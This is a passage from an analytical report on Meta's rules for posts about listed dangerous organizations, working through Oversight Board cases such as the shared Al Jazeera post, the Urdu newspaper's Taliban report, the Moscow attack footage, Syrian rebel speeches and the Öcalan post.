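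A user who wants to praise a clinic may be unable to meet this requirement by following the public rules, which describe three acceptable purposes: reporting news, discussing a group neutrally and condemning it. A patient thanking her doctor is not reporting news or condemning anyone, and Meta defines neutral discussion as speech that expresses no positive judgement. The internal list that The Intercept published includes "local community services", which might cover her post. Meta has not put that category on its policy page, so she would have to guess that mentioning it could help.

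Meta told the Oversight Board that its internal definition of a reference is broader than its public definition of an unclear reference, and the Board recommended publishing the internal one (*Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, 2025). One of the posts in that decision expressed pride in being Slavic and combined the words "Slavic Army" with a symbol that neo-Nazis and some pagans use. Meta considered the post a reference to white nationalism. A majority of the Board considered it glorification, while a minority thought it was neither and warned that the assumption behind "unclear references" could lead to unnecessary removals. Ordinary reviewers can hardly apply the category consistently when specialists with time to study a single post disagree this much.

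Examples would help, and the Oversight Board asked Meta in 2024 to publish several. As of October 2026, Meta's policy page has an example for every form of glorification, support and representation but none for unclear references.

The argument for the rule is that listed groups also spread propaganda that contains no violence, and a reviewer cannot tell a grateful patient from a press officer posing as one. Removing both messages stops the press officer, but it also removes the patient's post, even in the many cases where no press officer was involved. For the Arabic word "shaheed", the Board proposed a compromise under which Meta would need a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, before treating the word as an unclear reference. Applying this test to all favourable remarks would protect the patient, but it would also leave the press officer's message up unless Meta could show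 that he was passing it on for the group.

The rewrite may have done more to reduce penalties for users than to reduce removals. In the 2024 notice, Meta said it wanted to avoid unduly penalizing people for political discussion. Meta told the Oversight Board that, at least for symbols, it removes some unclear references without a strike but issues one for glorification.

### Five posts under the old and new rules

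Suppose Meta has listed an invented armed group, the River Brigade, and five users each write one of the posts below without a picture or further comment. The results are the author's reading of the published rules. Meta has not ruled on any of these posts, and a reviewer with the internal guidance might decide differently.

| Post | Praise rule, Tier 1 (2021–2023) | Current rule, Tier 1 | Current rule, Tier 2 |
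|---|---|---|---|
| "The River Brigade captured the port on Monday." | Probably no violation | Probably no violation | No violation |
| "The River Brigade runs the best clinics in the province." | Violation (praise) | Possible violation (unclear reference) | No violation |
| "Karim died fighting for the River Brigade. May he rest in peace." | Doubtful | Possible violation (unclear reference) | Probably no violation |
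| "The River Brigade was right to bomb the barracks." | Violation (praise) | Violation (glorification) | Violation (glorification) |
| "I have belonged to the River Brigade since 2019." | Violation (representation) | Violation (representation) | Violation (representation) |

The claim of membership is the easiest case. The justification is also clear as written, but it becomes difficult if it is changed slightly to give a motive without approving of the attack, as in "The River Brigade bombed the barracks because the army had shelled its villages." Under the public definition, that sentence should stay up in both tiers, but a reviewer who remembered Meta's September 11 example might remove it.

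The report about the port should be allowed, because Meta counts factual statements as neutral discussion. This is less certain for Tier 1 groups, because Meta also expects users to indicate their intent clearly, and a bare statement of fact does not do that. If reviewers took that requirement literally, they could remove almost any short post about a Tier 1 group.

The old rule did not mention grief, so it was unclear whether the mourner's post was allowed. Wishing a dead fighter peace could count as speaking positively about him or as simple politeness. The current definition of glorification does not seem to cover the post, which neither justifies nor celebrates the fighting. The remaining risk in Tier 1 may depend on who Karim was. In Meta's summary of the policy, the rule on unclear references covers a group's leaders, founders and prominent members, which suggests that it does not cover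 an ordinary fighter. But the post also names the Brigade, and Meta could treat that as the unclear reference.

If the Brigade is in Tier 1, a compliment about its clinics was certain to be removed under the old rule and may be removed under the new one. The rewrite changed nothing for the compliment in Tier 2, where the old rule covered only praise of violence. Whether the compliment is safe therefore still depends on the Brigade's tier, which the person who wrote it cannot look up.

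## News reporting and neutral discussion

Meta lets users mention listed groups if they are reporting news about them, discussing them neutrally or condemning them. The allowances matter most for Tier 1 groups, because Meta otherwise treats repeating such a group's official statements as support. Meta words them as follows:

| Allowance | What it covers | One of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| News reporting | Information that people share to raise awareness of local and global events involving a listed group or person | "Breaking News: Al-Shabab claimed responsibility for the attack in Somalia" |
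| Neutral discussion | Factual statements, commentary, questions and other information that express no positive judgement of the group or its behaviour | "Anders Breivik is one example of how complex the radicalization process can be" |
| Condemnation | Disapproval, disgust, rejection, criticism, mockery and other negative expressions | "Hitler's crimes shall never be forgotten ever." |

Anyone may use the allowance for news, not only journalists. During the Urdu newspaper case, Meta told the Oversight Board that a news report may include praise of a listed group, but neutral discussion may not. A post saying "Drivers say the Taliban have made the highway safe" is therefore allowed if the reviewer takes it for news, but may break the rule if the reviewer takes it for the user's own opinion.

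### Showing intent

Users must make their intent clear, and if it is ambiguous, Meta removes the post by default. In the Syrian case, Meta told the Oversight Board that its internal list of acceptable purposes has twelve categories, including ceasefires, treaties, disaster relief and legal discussion. The user must either name the subject explicitly or leave no doubt about it. In October 2025 the Board said the exception was not transparent enough because its public and internal versions differed so much.

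A newspaper article usually shows its purpose through its headline and layout. Somebody who shares the article may add no comment, because their friends will understand why they shared it. But a reviewer who doesn't know them sees a statement by a terrorist group with no explanation of why it was shared. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for Mention of the Taliban in news reporting*, law students from Humboldt University in Berlin pointed out that people who pass on information are unlikely to think to state their intent. They also accused Meta of shifting its own responsibility for free speech to its users.

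### A shared Al Jazeera post

On May 10, 2021, the al-Qassam Brigades, the military wing of Hamas, gave Israel until 6 p.m. to withdraw its soldiers from the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of Jerusalem. Al Jazeera's Arabic page posted the ultimatum with a photograph of two masked fighters. A Facebook user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared Al Jazeera's post and added one word, "Ooh".

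Another user reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator removed it, according to the Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post*. A routing error then sent the appeal to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic, relied on a machine translation and upheld the removal. Facebook put the user's account in read-only mode for three days and blocked it from livestreaming and advertising for thirty.

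Al Jazeera's original post stayed up throughout. Facebook's cross-check, a system of extra review for some prominent accounts, protected Al Jazeera's page but not ordinary users who shared its posts.

Facebook could not explain why both reviewers had found a violation. The Board found their decisions understandable because, under Facebook's rule at the time, any quotation from a listed person counted as support unless the user made a different intent explicit, and the caption "Ooh" did not. Facebook had not told users about this rule. After the Board took up the case, Facebook restored the post on the grounds that Al Jazeera's report was permitted and the caption was neutral. The Board's language experts said that the meaning of "Ooh" depended on how it was used and that it could be a neutral exclamation.

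In September 2021 the Board agreed that Facebook was right to restore the post. It held that individuals generally have as much right to repost a news story as a news organization has to publish it. Removing this copy also did little to reduce the effect of a threat that other outlets had reported worldwide. Several commenters on the case argued that such reports can warn people in danger. After the deadline passed, al-Qassam and other groups fired rockets at Jerusalem.

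The Board recommended that Facebook publish criteria and examples for the three allowances, translate rule changes faster, disclose more about governments' removal requests and commission an independent review of its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a case related to an Al Jazeera post* (2021) records that the company engaged the non-profit BSR for the review and promised its reviewers more examples. The company was less willing to show users examples of permitted posts because it feared they might make enforcement less effective. Users did not get the examples until the 2023 rewrite.

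The Board had also objected that Facebook said it "may" remove unclear posts but didn't explain how it would use that discretion. Meta later switched to removing such posts by default, which made matters worse for people who share news. A user who commented "Ooh" on an ultimatum would then have depended even more on a reviewer to recognize the comment as neutral.

### Good news about the Taliban

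The Urdu newspaper's post about girls' schools was harder for reviewers because the news reflected well on the Taliban. The Oversight Board held that the reporting allowance protected the post even though it could be read as speaking positively about the Taliban's plan. But Meta had not made this clear to its reviewers. Under its detailed guidance on praise, reviewers had to remove anything that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group. The guidance included almost nothing on how to recognize news and did not define "reporting on".

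After the second reviewer rejected the newspaper's appeal, Meta's software placed the post in a queue for likely mistakes, called High-Impact False Positive Override, but nobody reviewed it there. About 230 million people speak Urdu, but in mid-2022 fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue, and they had other duties. Meta's software had also ranked the post below others in the queue, which the Board thought was wrong for a news outlet's report on a matter of such public interest.

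Only about 300 people had seen the post, so the penalties may have harmed the newspaper more than the removal did. Meta gave both the page and its administrator a standard strike and a severe strike. It also barred the administrator from creating public content for three days, and from livestreaming and buying advertisements for longer. Meta later cancelled the strikes, but the administrator had already lost days of access to these features.

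The Board worried that journalists would censor themselves to avoid such penalties. A reporter who describes a Taliban announcement impartially leaves out the condemnation that a reviewer may be looking for. The Board also cited reports that some of the Taliban's opponents avoided naming it on Facebook because they feared mistaken penalties. If those reports are right, the rule was discouraging criticism of the Taliban that it expressly allows.

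In its recommendations on news reporting, the Board asked Meta to tell reviewers that a report may contain positive statements, give them examples from conflicts, measure how accurately they apply the reporting allowance, and assign more people to the queue for likely mistakes. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* (2022), the company agreed to clarify the guidance but promised only to assess whether it could measure accuracy and add reviewers.

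Meta's reply also helps explain why it has published so little about these errors. Reviewers did not have to record when they left a post up because of an allowance, since doing so would slow them down. Meta said it was exploring tags for this purpose. Without such records, it is hard to tell how often reviewers recognize a news report about a listed group.

### Footage of the Moscow attack

A clear statement of intent does not always protect a post. On March 22, 2024, gunmen killed at least 143 people at a concert hall in Moscow, and an Islamic State affiliate claimed responsibility. Three Facebook users posted images of the attack. One asked what was happening in Russia and offered prayers for those affected, another wrote that terrorism had no place in the world, and the third gave the reported death toll and Ukraine's denial of involvement.

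Meta removed all three posts, according to the Oversight Board's *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024). Meta had already examined the same video in another user's post and added it to a matching bank, so its software deleted the first two posts within minutes. A human reviewer removed the third, which contained a still image from the attack. Meta gave no strikes for the automatic removals, but it gave the third user a strike and restricted their account for 30 days. It withdrew the strike after the Board selected the case.

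Reviewers must remove images that show victims at the moment of a listed attack "regardless of sharing context", so the allowances for news and condemnation do not apply. Meta told the Board that this policy limits copycat attacks, denies the attackers propaganda and protects the dignity of victims who never agreed to appear. Meta acknowledged that the policy could also make people less aware of events of public concern.

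The Board agreed that all three posts broke the rule, but a majority wanted them restored under the newsworthiness allowance, a separate exception that lets Meta leave up rule-breaking content if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. The majority saw no clear risk that the posts would radicalize anyone, and the victims were not easily identifiable. Tens of millions of Russians had already watched the video on state media and Russian social networks, while President Putin was claiming that the attack had links to Ukraine. A warning screen and an age limit would have restricted speech less than removal did.

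A minority would have upheld the removals. It agreed that the posts were unlikely to incite violence, but it gave more weight to the families of people whose deaths the footage showed. It argued that users could discuss the attack or challenge the Russian government's account of it without showing the killings. This is a good argument that commentary does not need the footage, but it is less persuasive for the first user, who was sharing the video to find out what was happening.

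The majority recommended allowing such footage behind a warning screen if a bystander filmed it, the victims are not identifiable and the user is reporting, condemning or raising awareness. Meta restored the three posts with warning screens. According to Meta's *Footage of Terrorist Attack in Moscow Bundle* (2024), the company had already considered warning screens in a policy review, where concerns were raised that supporters of an attack would reuse the footage to glorify it. Meta agreed to study the idea further and promised a more detailed update in 2026.

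After that policy review, Meta decided to limit the full ban on such images to a period following each attack, and to remove them without strikes during that period. Afterwards, it would remove only images that users share with glorification, support or representation. Dropping strikes helps people who share footage in good faith, but the full ban still applies while the attack is news.

The Board also asked Meta to move the ban to the "We remove" section of its policy, because readers of that section could otherwise conclude that news reporting was an exception. Meta agreed, but as of October 2026 its policy page still had the ban in the two places where the Board had found it confusing.

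### Speeches from the Syrian war

In late 2024, as Hayat Tahrir al-Sham advanced through Syria, two Facebook users there posted speeches by its commanders. On November 28, a self-described journalist posted a video of a masked commander urging his fighters to "attack your enemies and suffocate them" and telling Assad's soldiers that they could only die, flee or defect. The journalist's caption named the commander and included hashtags for the offensive and its military command. A user reported the video, and Meta removed it within 15 minutes, after it had received almost 5,000 views.

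On December 7 the administrator of a public page posted a photograph of the group's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with an excerpt from a speech he had given that day. Al-Sharaa congratulated his fighters and told them to spend their bullets only on the enemy, "for Damascus awaits you". The administrator added no caption. Meta's software removed the post within minutes, and al-Sharaa's forces entered Damascus the next day.

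Meta gave both users severe strikes, stopped them from livestreaming and reduced the reach of their pages. It told the Oversight Board that both posts passed on a terrorist group's official communications. The administrator's post had no caption, so the administrator's purpose was unclear. The journalist had written a caption, but Meta said it repeated facts from the video without adding context or explanation. The group appeared to have produced the video, and the journalist had posted the speech in full, without editing to show it was news.

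In October 2025 the Board agreed that both posts broke the rule and Meta's separate rule against inciting violence. Even a brief comment might have made them permissible under the dangerous organizations policy. But a majority held that people in a fast-moving war write in shorthand, and that people under a repressive government may have good reason to say little about the messages they share. Syrians who followed the page could have understood its purpose even if an outsider could not. The majority therefore ordered Meta to restore both posts under the newsworthiness allowance.

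That allowance was unlikely to help these users at the time, because only Meta's content policy team can grant it, after someone has escalated the post. Meta granted it 32 times between June 2023 and June 2024, and not at all in the months before Assad fell.

The majority was mainly concerned that Meta's rule could deprive civilians of information about one side of the war. Assad's government also controlled the traditional media, so people in Damascus could hear from the army defending the city more easily than from the force approaching it. The majority thought the speeches could help residents judge how the war was going and stay safe. In its comment on the case, SMEX (2025) argued that Meta's policies had led to the removal of content vital for public understanding and documentation in Syria and the wider region.

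The rules on threats added to the imbalance. Meta allows some calls for violence against listed groups but not against regular armies, even if those armies have committed crimes against humanity. Assad's supporters could therefore call for attacks on the rebels, but the rebels' supporters could not call for attacks on his army.

A minority of the Board considered the posts too dangerous to restore. Both posts relayed, without comment, orders to kill from influential leaders of an armed group. The minority believed that by restoring them, Meta would in effect let the group use the platform through other people's accounts. It also thought that the posts offered civilians little practical information, and that Syrians could have found more objective updates elsewhere on social media, in posts that did not break the rules.

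The Oversight Board's minority is right that a family in Damascus learns little about which road is safe from an order to shoot. But its argument depends on how much other news about the rebels was available, and nobody has published a measurement of that. The Board asked Meta to study posts the company had removed from several conflicts and compare the harm they might have caused with the information people lost. Meta replied in December 2025 that it did not expect to do formal research on the subject and would gather views from outside experts instead. It declared the recommendation partly implemented.

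The Board also recommended adding a new measure to Meta's protocol for crises. In a war, Meta could publicly suspend the ban on sharing a listed group's statements, suspend strikes for posts with unclear intent, or teach users how to share such statements permissibly. Meta restored the two posts but said only that it would assess whether the new measure was feasible. (The Board's third recommendation asked how Meta's rules take account of the laws of war, and Meta promised details in its next human rights report.)

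Meta has already suspended this rule at least once. From late August to September 3, 2021, users could post the Taliban's public statements without reporting on, discussing or condemning them, according to internal documents that the Oversight Board cited in the Urdu newspaper case. Meta later made a similar exception for al-Sharaa's presidential statements. These precedents suggest that Meta can suspend the ban when it wants to. The Board's proposal differs mainly in requiring Meta to tell the public.

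### Errors after the rewrite

Several later cases involved simpler mistakes. In the Oversight Board's *Washington Post article on Israel Palestine* (2024), Meta had removed a user's post sharing a Washington Post article about the war between Israel and Hamas. Meta conceded that the post mentioned Hamas only in the context of news and restored it. As far as the decision shows, the user had not added a militant's video or speech, so a reviewer had little reason to suspect support.

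Meta's *Journalistic Video on Somalia's Future* (2025) describes the removal of a news clip about an international conference in Somalia. The clip showed a journalist interviewing people there, as well as leaders and flags of the militant group al-Shabaab. Meta admitted its mistake after the Oversight Board asked about the post. The Board spoke of "continued overenforcement", noting that a verified journalist had posted the clip and a mainstream broadcaster had aired it. An earlier decision covered two posts about al-Shabaab that Meta had wrongly removed, one reporting on the group and the other condemning it.

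The Oversight Board's *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front* (2026) concerns two users who shared an Ethiopian political party's statement announcing the return of its head office in Addis Ababa. Meta admitted that it had removed both posts in error. The list that leaked in 2021 included the Oromo Liberation Army, an armed group with a similar name, so Meta's reviewers or software may have confused the two groups.

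The Ethiopian posts concerned an event in June 2025, so Meta removed them well after its 2023 rewrite. The new wording therefore did not end mistaken removals of political news. These cases do not show whether such removals became more or less common, because the Board hears only a small selection of appeals. Meta corrected all three cases only after they reached the Board, and the number of similar posts that never got that far is unknown.

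### Telling news from propaganda

The best argument for Meta's caution is that accurate reporting can still help a listed group. The Urdu newspaper correctly reported the Taliban's announcement, but the regime did not reopen the schools as promised. Girls aged 12 and older still could not attend when the Oversight Board ruled in September 2022. The original post might therefore have led readers to think better of the Taliban because of a false promise. The Board replied that people still needed the information. Without it, they could hardly hold the Taliban to its promise.

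Propagandists can also present themselves as journalists. In a case about the 2023 Greek elections, Meta told the Oversight Board that its allowances were not meant to let third parties distribute a listed group's official propaganda or campaign material. Some Board members thought that even Al Jazeera's report gave so little context for al-Qassam's ultimatum that it could relay the threat.

One of the law students' comments in the Oversight Board appendix made a related argument for removing posts when their purpose is unclear. If users casually repeat a terrorist organization's announcements, people may start to treat them as government information. But the students would not have required users to state their intent when sharing announcements about people's basic rights from a group that actually holds power. This exception would have protected the post about girls' schools.

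Meta's explanations in the Syrian case show how it now tries to distinguish reporting from propaganda. It considers whether a news organization or the group itself produced the material, whether the user edited it, and whether the caption adds context or merely repeats what the speaker said. Meta presumably uses these signs because reviewers can check them more easily than a user's motives. However, a professional propagandist can also learn them more easily than a bystander who has never read the policy.

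The user's connection to the group may be better evidence. The majority in the Syrian case distinguished the two users from an official account of a warring party, whose intent to incite was much clearer. Checking for such a connection would protect more bystanders, but it would take longer than reading a caption and would miss supporters who hide their ties.

Under Meta's present approach, "Ooh" was enough for the user in Egypt, but the Syrian journalist's caption was not, even though it named the speaker and the offensive. The Egyptian user had shared an Al Jazeera report, while the Syrian had shared a video made by the rebels themselves. Meta can reasonably be more suspicious of a rebel video, but this favours people who can share from an established news organization, and in Assad's Syria the government controlled most of the other sources.

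## Sympathy, mourning and claims about rights

Many people mention a listed group for reasons other than reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation. They may want a prisoner treated better, mourn a dead leader, or share a group's political aim but reject its methods. Whether their posts stay up depends on how Meta distinguishes sympathy for a person or agreement with a cause from approval of violence.

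### A post about Abdullah Öcalan

Abdullah Öcalan helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which has used violence to pursue an independent Kurdish state. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Turkey designate it as a terrorist organization. Turkey has held Öcalan on the prison island of Imrali since 1999.

On January 25, 2021, a user in the United States shared Öcalan's picture on Instagram with the words "y'all ready for this conversation". In the caption, the user wrote that it was time to talk about ending Öcalan's isolation and called solitary confinement inhumane. The user suggested hunger strikes, protests, legal action, op-eds, reading groups and memes, but did not mention the PKK, demand Öcalan's release or endorse violence.

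Facebook's software flagged the post, and a moderator removed it on February 12 as a call to action in support of Öcalan and the PKK, according to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan’s isolation*. Facebook told the user that the pandemic had left it without the capacity to hear an appeal. A second moderator reviewed the post anyway and agreed with the first.

Facebook's internal guidance defined a call to action as directing an audience to do something to further a listed organization or its cause. A protest against Öcalan's isolation fits that definition only if better treatment for the PKK's founder is part of the PKK's cause, as both moderators apparently thought.

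### Guidance lost for three years

After the Oversight Board took the case, Facebook discovered that it had written guidance on this subject in 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment. The guidance let users discuss a listed person's conditions of confinement. It also let them call for the person's release, which Facebook otherwise treated as support, if they were advocating peace or debating the imprisonment.

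Facebook had failed to transfer this guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018 and had not shared it across its policy team. The text remained in a training annex that moderators could hardly find during ordinary work. Facebook restored the post on April 23, 2021, but still had not restored the guidance by June 29.

Nobody knows how many other posts Facebook wrongly removed in those three years. It told the Oversight Board that counting them was not technically feasible. Facebook did not measure error rates for individual rules within the policy, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance, so it could not have detected the loss from its own statistics. Users could not point out the loss either, because Facebook had never mentioned the exception in its public rules.

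In July 2021 the Board overturned the removal and ruled that the post should have stayed up even without the lost guidance. The user had encouraged only discussion and peaceful action, about an issue that international bodies had also raised. United Nations standards on the treatment of prisoners call for a ban on prolonged solitary confinement.

The user was probably more sympathetic to Öcalan than the post showed. In the appeal, the user compared him to Nelson Mandela and hoped to start a discussion of his philosophy. The Board nonetheless judged the post by its content and found that it expressed no support for Öcalan's ideology. This approach protects sympathisers who make a claim about rights without stating their wider opinions.

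### The human-rights allowance

The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook protect discussion of prison conditions, torture, unfair trials, unlawful executions, enforced disappearances and the removal of citizenship, along with calls to hold those responsible to account. A post would lose this protection if it also incited violence, recruited members or encouraged material support.

Facebook (2021) promised in its August 6 reply to restore the old guidance within two weeks and to add the subject to its public rules by the end of the year. Meta now allows discussion of the human rights of listed people and members of listed groups, unless the post also glorifies, supports or represents a listed entity or breaks another rule. Meta gives examples for its allowances for news, neutral discussion and condemnation, but not for this one.

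Facebook rejected a recommendation to check whether its classifiers had learned from the mistaken removals. It explained that moderators answer a series of guiding questions about each post, and that their answers help train the classifiers. Facebook said the loss of the guidance had not affected the classifiers because the guidance was in separate reference material. This explanation does not address the possibility that moderators who lacked the guidance wrongly answered that posts broke the rules, and that the classifiers learned from those answers.

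The Board also asked Facebook to tell users when a government had prompted a removal. The Board had no reason to believe that Turkey or any other government had reported this post, but neither it nor the user could have known if one had. Facebook agreed to work on notices for removals that followed a formal government report. At the time, it handled such reports the same way as users' reports and could not count them separately.

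### Critics mistaken for supporters

In October 2020 a Facebook user posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. According to the quotation, arguments should appeal to emotion rather than intellect, and truth mattered less than tactics. The user meant to criticize Donald Trump's presidency but added no comment. The user had first shared the post two years earlier without any trouble, and Facebook's "memory" feature prompted them to share it again.

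This time Facebook removed the post. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-005-FB-UA*, Facebook applied the same rule on quotations that it later used against the shared Al Jazeera post, and the rule applied even though the attribution to Goebbels was wrong. Comments from the user's friends showed that they understood the comparison with Trump, but Facebook's moderators looked only at the post itself.

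The Board overturned the removal on January 28, 2021, and Facebook restored the post, according to Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*. The Board accepted that a platform moderating posts at this scale may need to remove some that lack context. But here the quotation did not promote Nazi ideology, and the friends' comments, the user's location and the timing during an election campaign suggested a political purpose.

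Platforms may remove a post that quotes a Nazi leader even when the user explains why they are quoting him. Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Goebbels quote* (2024), from a case-law database at Columbia University, describes four posts that quoted a line attributed to Goebbels about repeating a lie until it becomes the truth. Each user had either compared Nazi Germany with present-day politics or discussed how misinformation threatens free expression. Meta removed all four posts, though its policy already allowed neutral discussion and condemnation.

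Facebook removed another critic's post in November 2020, although the post named no listed group. A user in India had shared a 17-minute interview from a Punjabi-language media company. In the accompanying text, the user accused the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organization with close ties to India's ruling party, of threatening to kill Sikhs. The user feared a repeat of 1984, when Hindu mobs massacred members of the Sikh minority.

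One person reported the post for terrorism, and a moderator removed it. The removal automatically restricted the user's account, and Facebook said it could not hear an appeal because of the pandemic. After the Oversight Board identified the case for review, Facebook admitted its mistake and restored the post. The company could not identify any words that might have broken the rule. It blamed the video's length and complexity and said moderators could not always watch videos in full.

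The Oversight Board's *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India* points out that the post would have been allowed even if Facebook had listed the RSS, because the user clearly criticized it. The only group the post praised was India's protesting farmers. Facebook had not translated its public rules or its moderators' internal guidance into Punjabi, which has 30 million speakers in India. The Board warned that errors like this could silence minorities trying to answer hateful speech about them.

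### Trump's posts during the Capitol riot

On January 6, 2021, a mob stormed the US Capitol as Congress counted the votes from the 2020 presidential election. Five people died. At 4:21 p.m., while the riot continued, President Trump posted a video in which he repeated his false claim that the election was stolen and asked the rioters to go home in peace. He also told them, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video 80 minutes later.

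Shortly after 6 p.m., as the police were securing the building, Trump wrote that such things happen when "great patriots" lose an election victory unfairly. He again told people to go home in peace, and added, "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed this post within eight minutes and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely.

Facebook had designated the storming of the Capitol a violating event, so its ban on praise covered the people who took part. Trump's representatives told the Oversight Board that both of his posts had called for peace and respect for the police. Facebook acknowledged the appeal for peace but thought that "I know how you feel" suggested a common purpose with the rioters.

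In *Former President Trump's suspension*, the Oversight Board upheld the removals. It found that the affectionate words and the phrases "great patriots" and "remember this day forever" praised or supported people engaged in violence. It also considered the danger at the time and Trump's influence over his 35 million Facebook followers. It rejected the indefinite suspension because Facebook's rules did not provide for one. Facebook replaced it with a two-year ban in June 2021, according to the lawyer Kelsey Farish.

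Trump's first post is hard to classify as sympathy or approval, because "We love you" expresses no opinion about the break-in. A mother might write the same words to a son imprisoned for taking part in the riot. The words mattered more coming from a president whose supporters were still inside the Capitol and who had just told them that their grievance was justified.

A minority of the Oversight Board would also have found that the posts broke Facebook's rule against violence and incitement, because they combined claims of a stolen election with praise of the rioters. This conduct-based approach fits the case well because it doesn't depend on whether Facebook has designated the event, and it would not prohibit the mother's message.

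### Mourning Qassem Soleimani

An American missile strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on January 3, 2020. He was a commander in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that the United States had designated a terrorist organization in April 2019. Instagram closed Soleimani's account the same month, and after his death it also removed other people's posts about him.

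One of those people was Alireza Jahanbakhsh, an Iranian footballer playing in England, who had posted a photograph of Soleimani. Instagram also removed four posts related to Soleimani by Emadeddin Baghi, a journalist and human rights activist. It later restored them, as Facebook confirmed in The Hill's *Instagram takes heat for removing pro-Soleimani content*. The International Federation of Journalists reported that Instagram had suspended at least 15 Iranian journalists' accounts, according to Zakrzewski's *Instagram faces backlash for removing posts supporting Soleimani* (2020).

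Facebook told CNN (2020) that it was complying with US sanctions. It said it removed posts that commended the actions of sanctioned people and sought to help further those actions. A photograph of the dead general Qassem Soleimani hardly meets both conditions, unless its caption does much more than mourn him. Twitter, another American company, told CNN it would leave up posts supporting Soleimani if they broke none of its own rules.

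Newcomb (2020) reports in *Facebook criticized for deleting posts supporting Iranian general killed by U.S.* that critics questioned Facebook's reading of the law. Twitter's decision shows that American companies disagreed about whether sanctions required them to remove users' tributes. It doesn't prove the critics right, since Twitter may simply have accepted more legal risk.

The removals also went beyond Meta's published definition of a terrorist, which covers only non-state actors. Soleimani was a general in a state's armed forces. Meta's ban covers the Guard Corps because of the US designation, so a US foreign policy decision determined how Iranians could mourn one of their generals on Instagram, one of the few Western social networks that Iran did not block.

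### Mourning Ismail Haniyeh

On July 31, 2024, an attack in Iran, presumably by Israel, killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, posted a video of himself offering condolences to a Hamas official by phone. He also posted a picture of himself embracing Haniyeh and wrote that Haniyeh's "torch of struggle" would keep burning.

Meta removed Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's posts about the assassination of Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh from Facebook and Instagram, according to The Diplomat's *Meta Apologizes to Malaysia for Deletion of PM's Posts on Hamas Assassination* (2024). Anwar accused the company of cowardice and of serving Israel, and his office summoned Meta's representatives. Within a week of the killing, Meta apologized for an "operational error" and restored the posts. In May it had also deleted and restored Anwar's posts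 about meeting Haniyeh in Qatar, and called that removal an error too.

Meta restored the condolences with a label saying that it allowed them "for public awareness". A note explained that Meta sometimes allows content that would otherwise break its rules, and The Times of Israel's *Meta says Malaysian PM Anwar’s condolence posts for Haniyeh removed in error* reported that the label led to the exception for newsworthy content. So Meta's error was apparently failing to make an exception for a prime minister, and it still considered the condolences a violation.

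Only Meta's content policy team can grant that exception, and an ordinary Malaysian who posted the same picture and words would have had little chance of getting it. They also could not have summoned Meta's representatives to explain the removal. There is a good case for letting citizens see what their prime minister says about Hamas, but his condolences probably did more to honour Haniyeh than an unknown mourner's would have.

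Trump's position counted against him. Facebook did not apply the newsworthiness exception to his posts, and the Oversight Board said that newsworthiness should not take priority when a platform must act urgently to prevent serious harm. Trump, unlike Anwar, was addressing a crowd during a riot, which is a better reason for treating the two leaders differently than anything in the wording of their posts.

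### Person, cause and violence

Small changes in the wording of a post about Öcalan can change whether Meta's policy allows it. The results below assume that Meta still lists the PKK in Tier 1. They follow from the published policy and, for the call to free Öcalan, from Facebook's position in 2021. Meta has not ruled on any of the example sentences.

| Post | What it expresses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
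| "Nobody should spend years in solitary confinement, not even Öcalan." | A claim about his rights | Allowed |
| "Like the PKK, I want a Kurdish state, but by peaceful means." | Agreement with a political aim | Probably allowed |
| "Free Öcalan!" | Sympathy for him, and perhaps for his cause | Uncertain; Facebook treated such calls as support unless the context showed otherwise |
| "Öcalan is a great thinker." | Admiration | Possible removal as an unclear reference |
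| "The PKK was right to attack the barracks." | Approval of violence | Removal as glorification |

Claims about rights are the easiest to protect because they would apply to any prisoner, so a reviewer does not have to know what the user thinks of Öcalan. But the allowance becomes less certain once the user proposes a remedy. Arguing that a court convicted Öcalan unfairly is a discussion of his human rights, but demanding his release for that reason may count as support. Meta's public policy does not specify whether the allowance for discussing human rights or the ban on support takes precedence.

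Posts that express a political aim shared with a banned organization should also be allowed, since the policy permits peaceful advocacy for political outcomes. But when a user names the PKK, a reviewer has a reason to look for praise of it. Adding the words "by peaceful means" helps, but people who agree with a cause do not usually think to do so.

Tributes to leaders are the hardest posts to judge, because a leader's public life may be inseparable from the group's violence. Anwar's "struggle" could mean the Palestinians' political struggle or Hamas's armed one. Meta's published policy does not mention condolences, so a reviewer can treat a tribute as an unclear reference if it contains any praise of the dead leader.

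### Admiration and recruitment

A tribute can help a recruiter even if it does not mention violence. When enough people honour a dead commander, a young man may come to see joining the commander's organization as respectable. The people who comment on the tribute may also be the ones the recruiter would most want to approach in private.

Richard Nephew, a sanctions expert at Columbia University, told CNN that posts supporting General Soleimani could arguably help the Iranian government and the Guard Corps, which would violate sanctions. But he called it a "murky area" and thought companies made mistakes in both directions. He was making a legal argument and did not claim that the posts had persuaded anyone to join the Guard Corps.

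The recruitment argument is strongest when the organization itself is behind the tributes. It is weaker for a footballer mourning a general whom his government honours, because Iranians would still hear the general praised if the photograph were removed. It is weaker still for the Öcalan post, which asked readers to consider how Turkey treated a prisoner and gave them little reason to admire him.

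Removals can also help the people they are meant to weaken. Iran's government condemned Instagram as undemocratic and created a web page where users could submit examples of deleted posts. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, used his own deleted posts to accuse Meta of suppressing the Palestinian cause. Both governments could claim to defend free expression against an American company, regardless of their own records on free expression.

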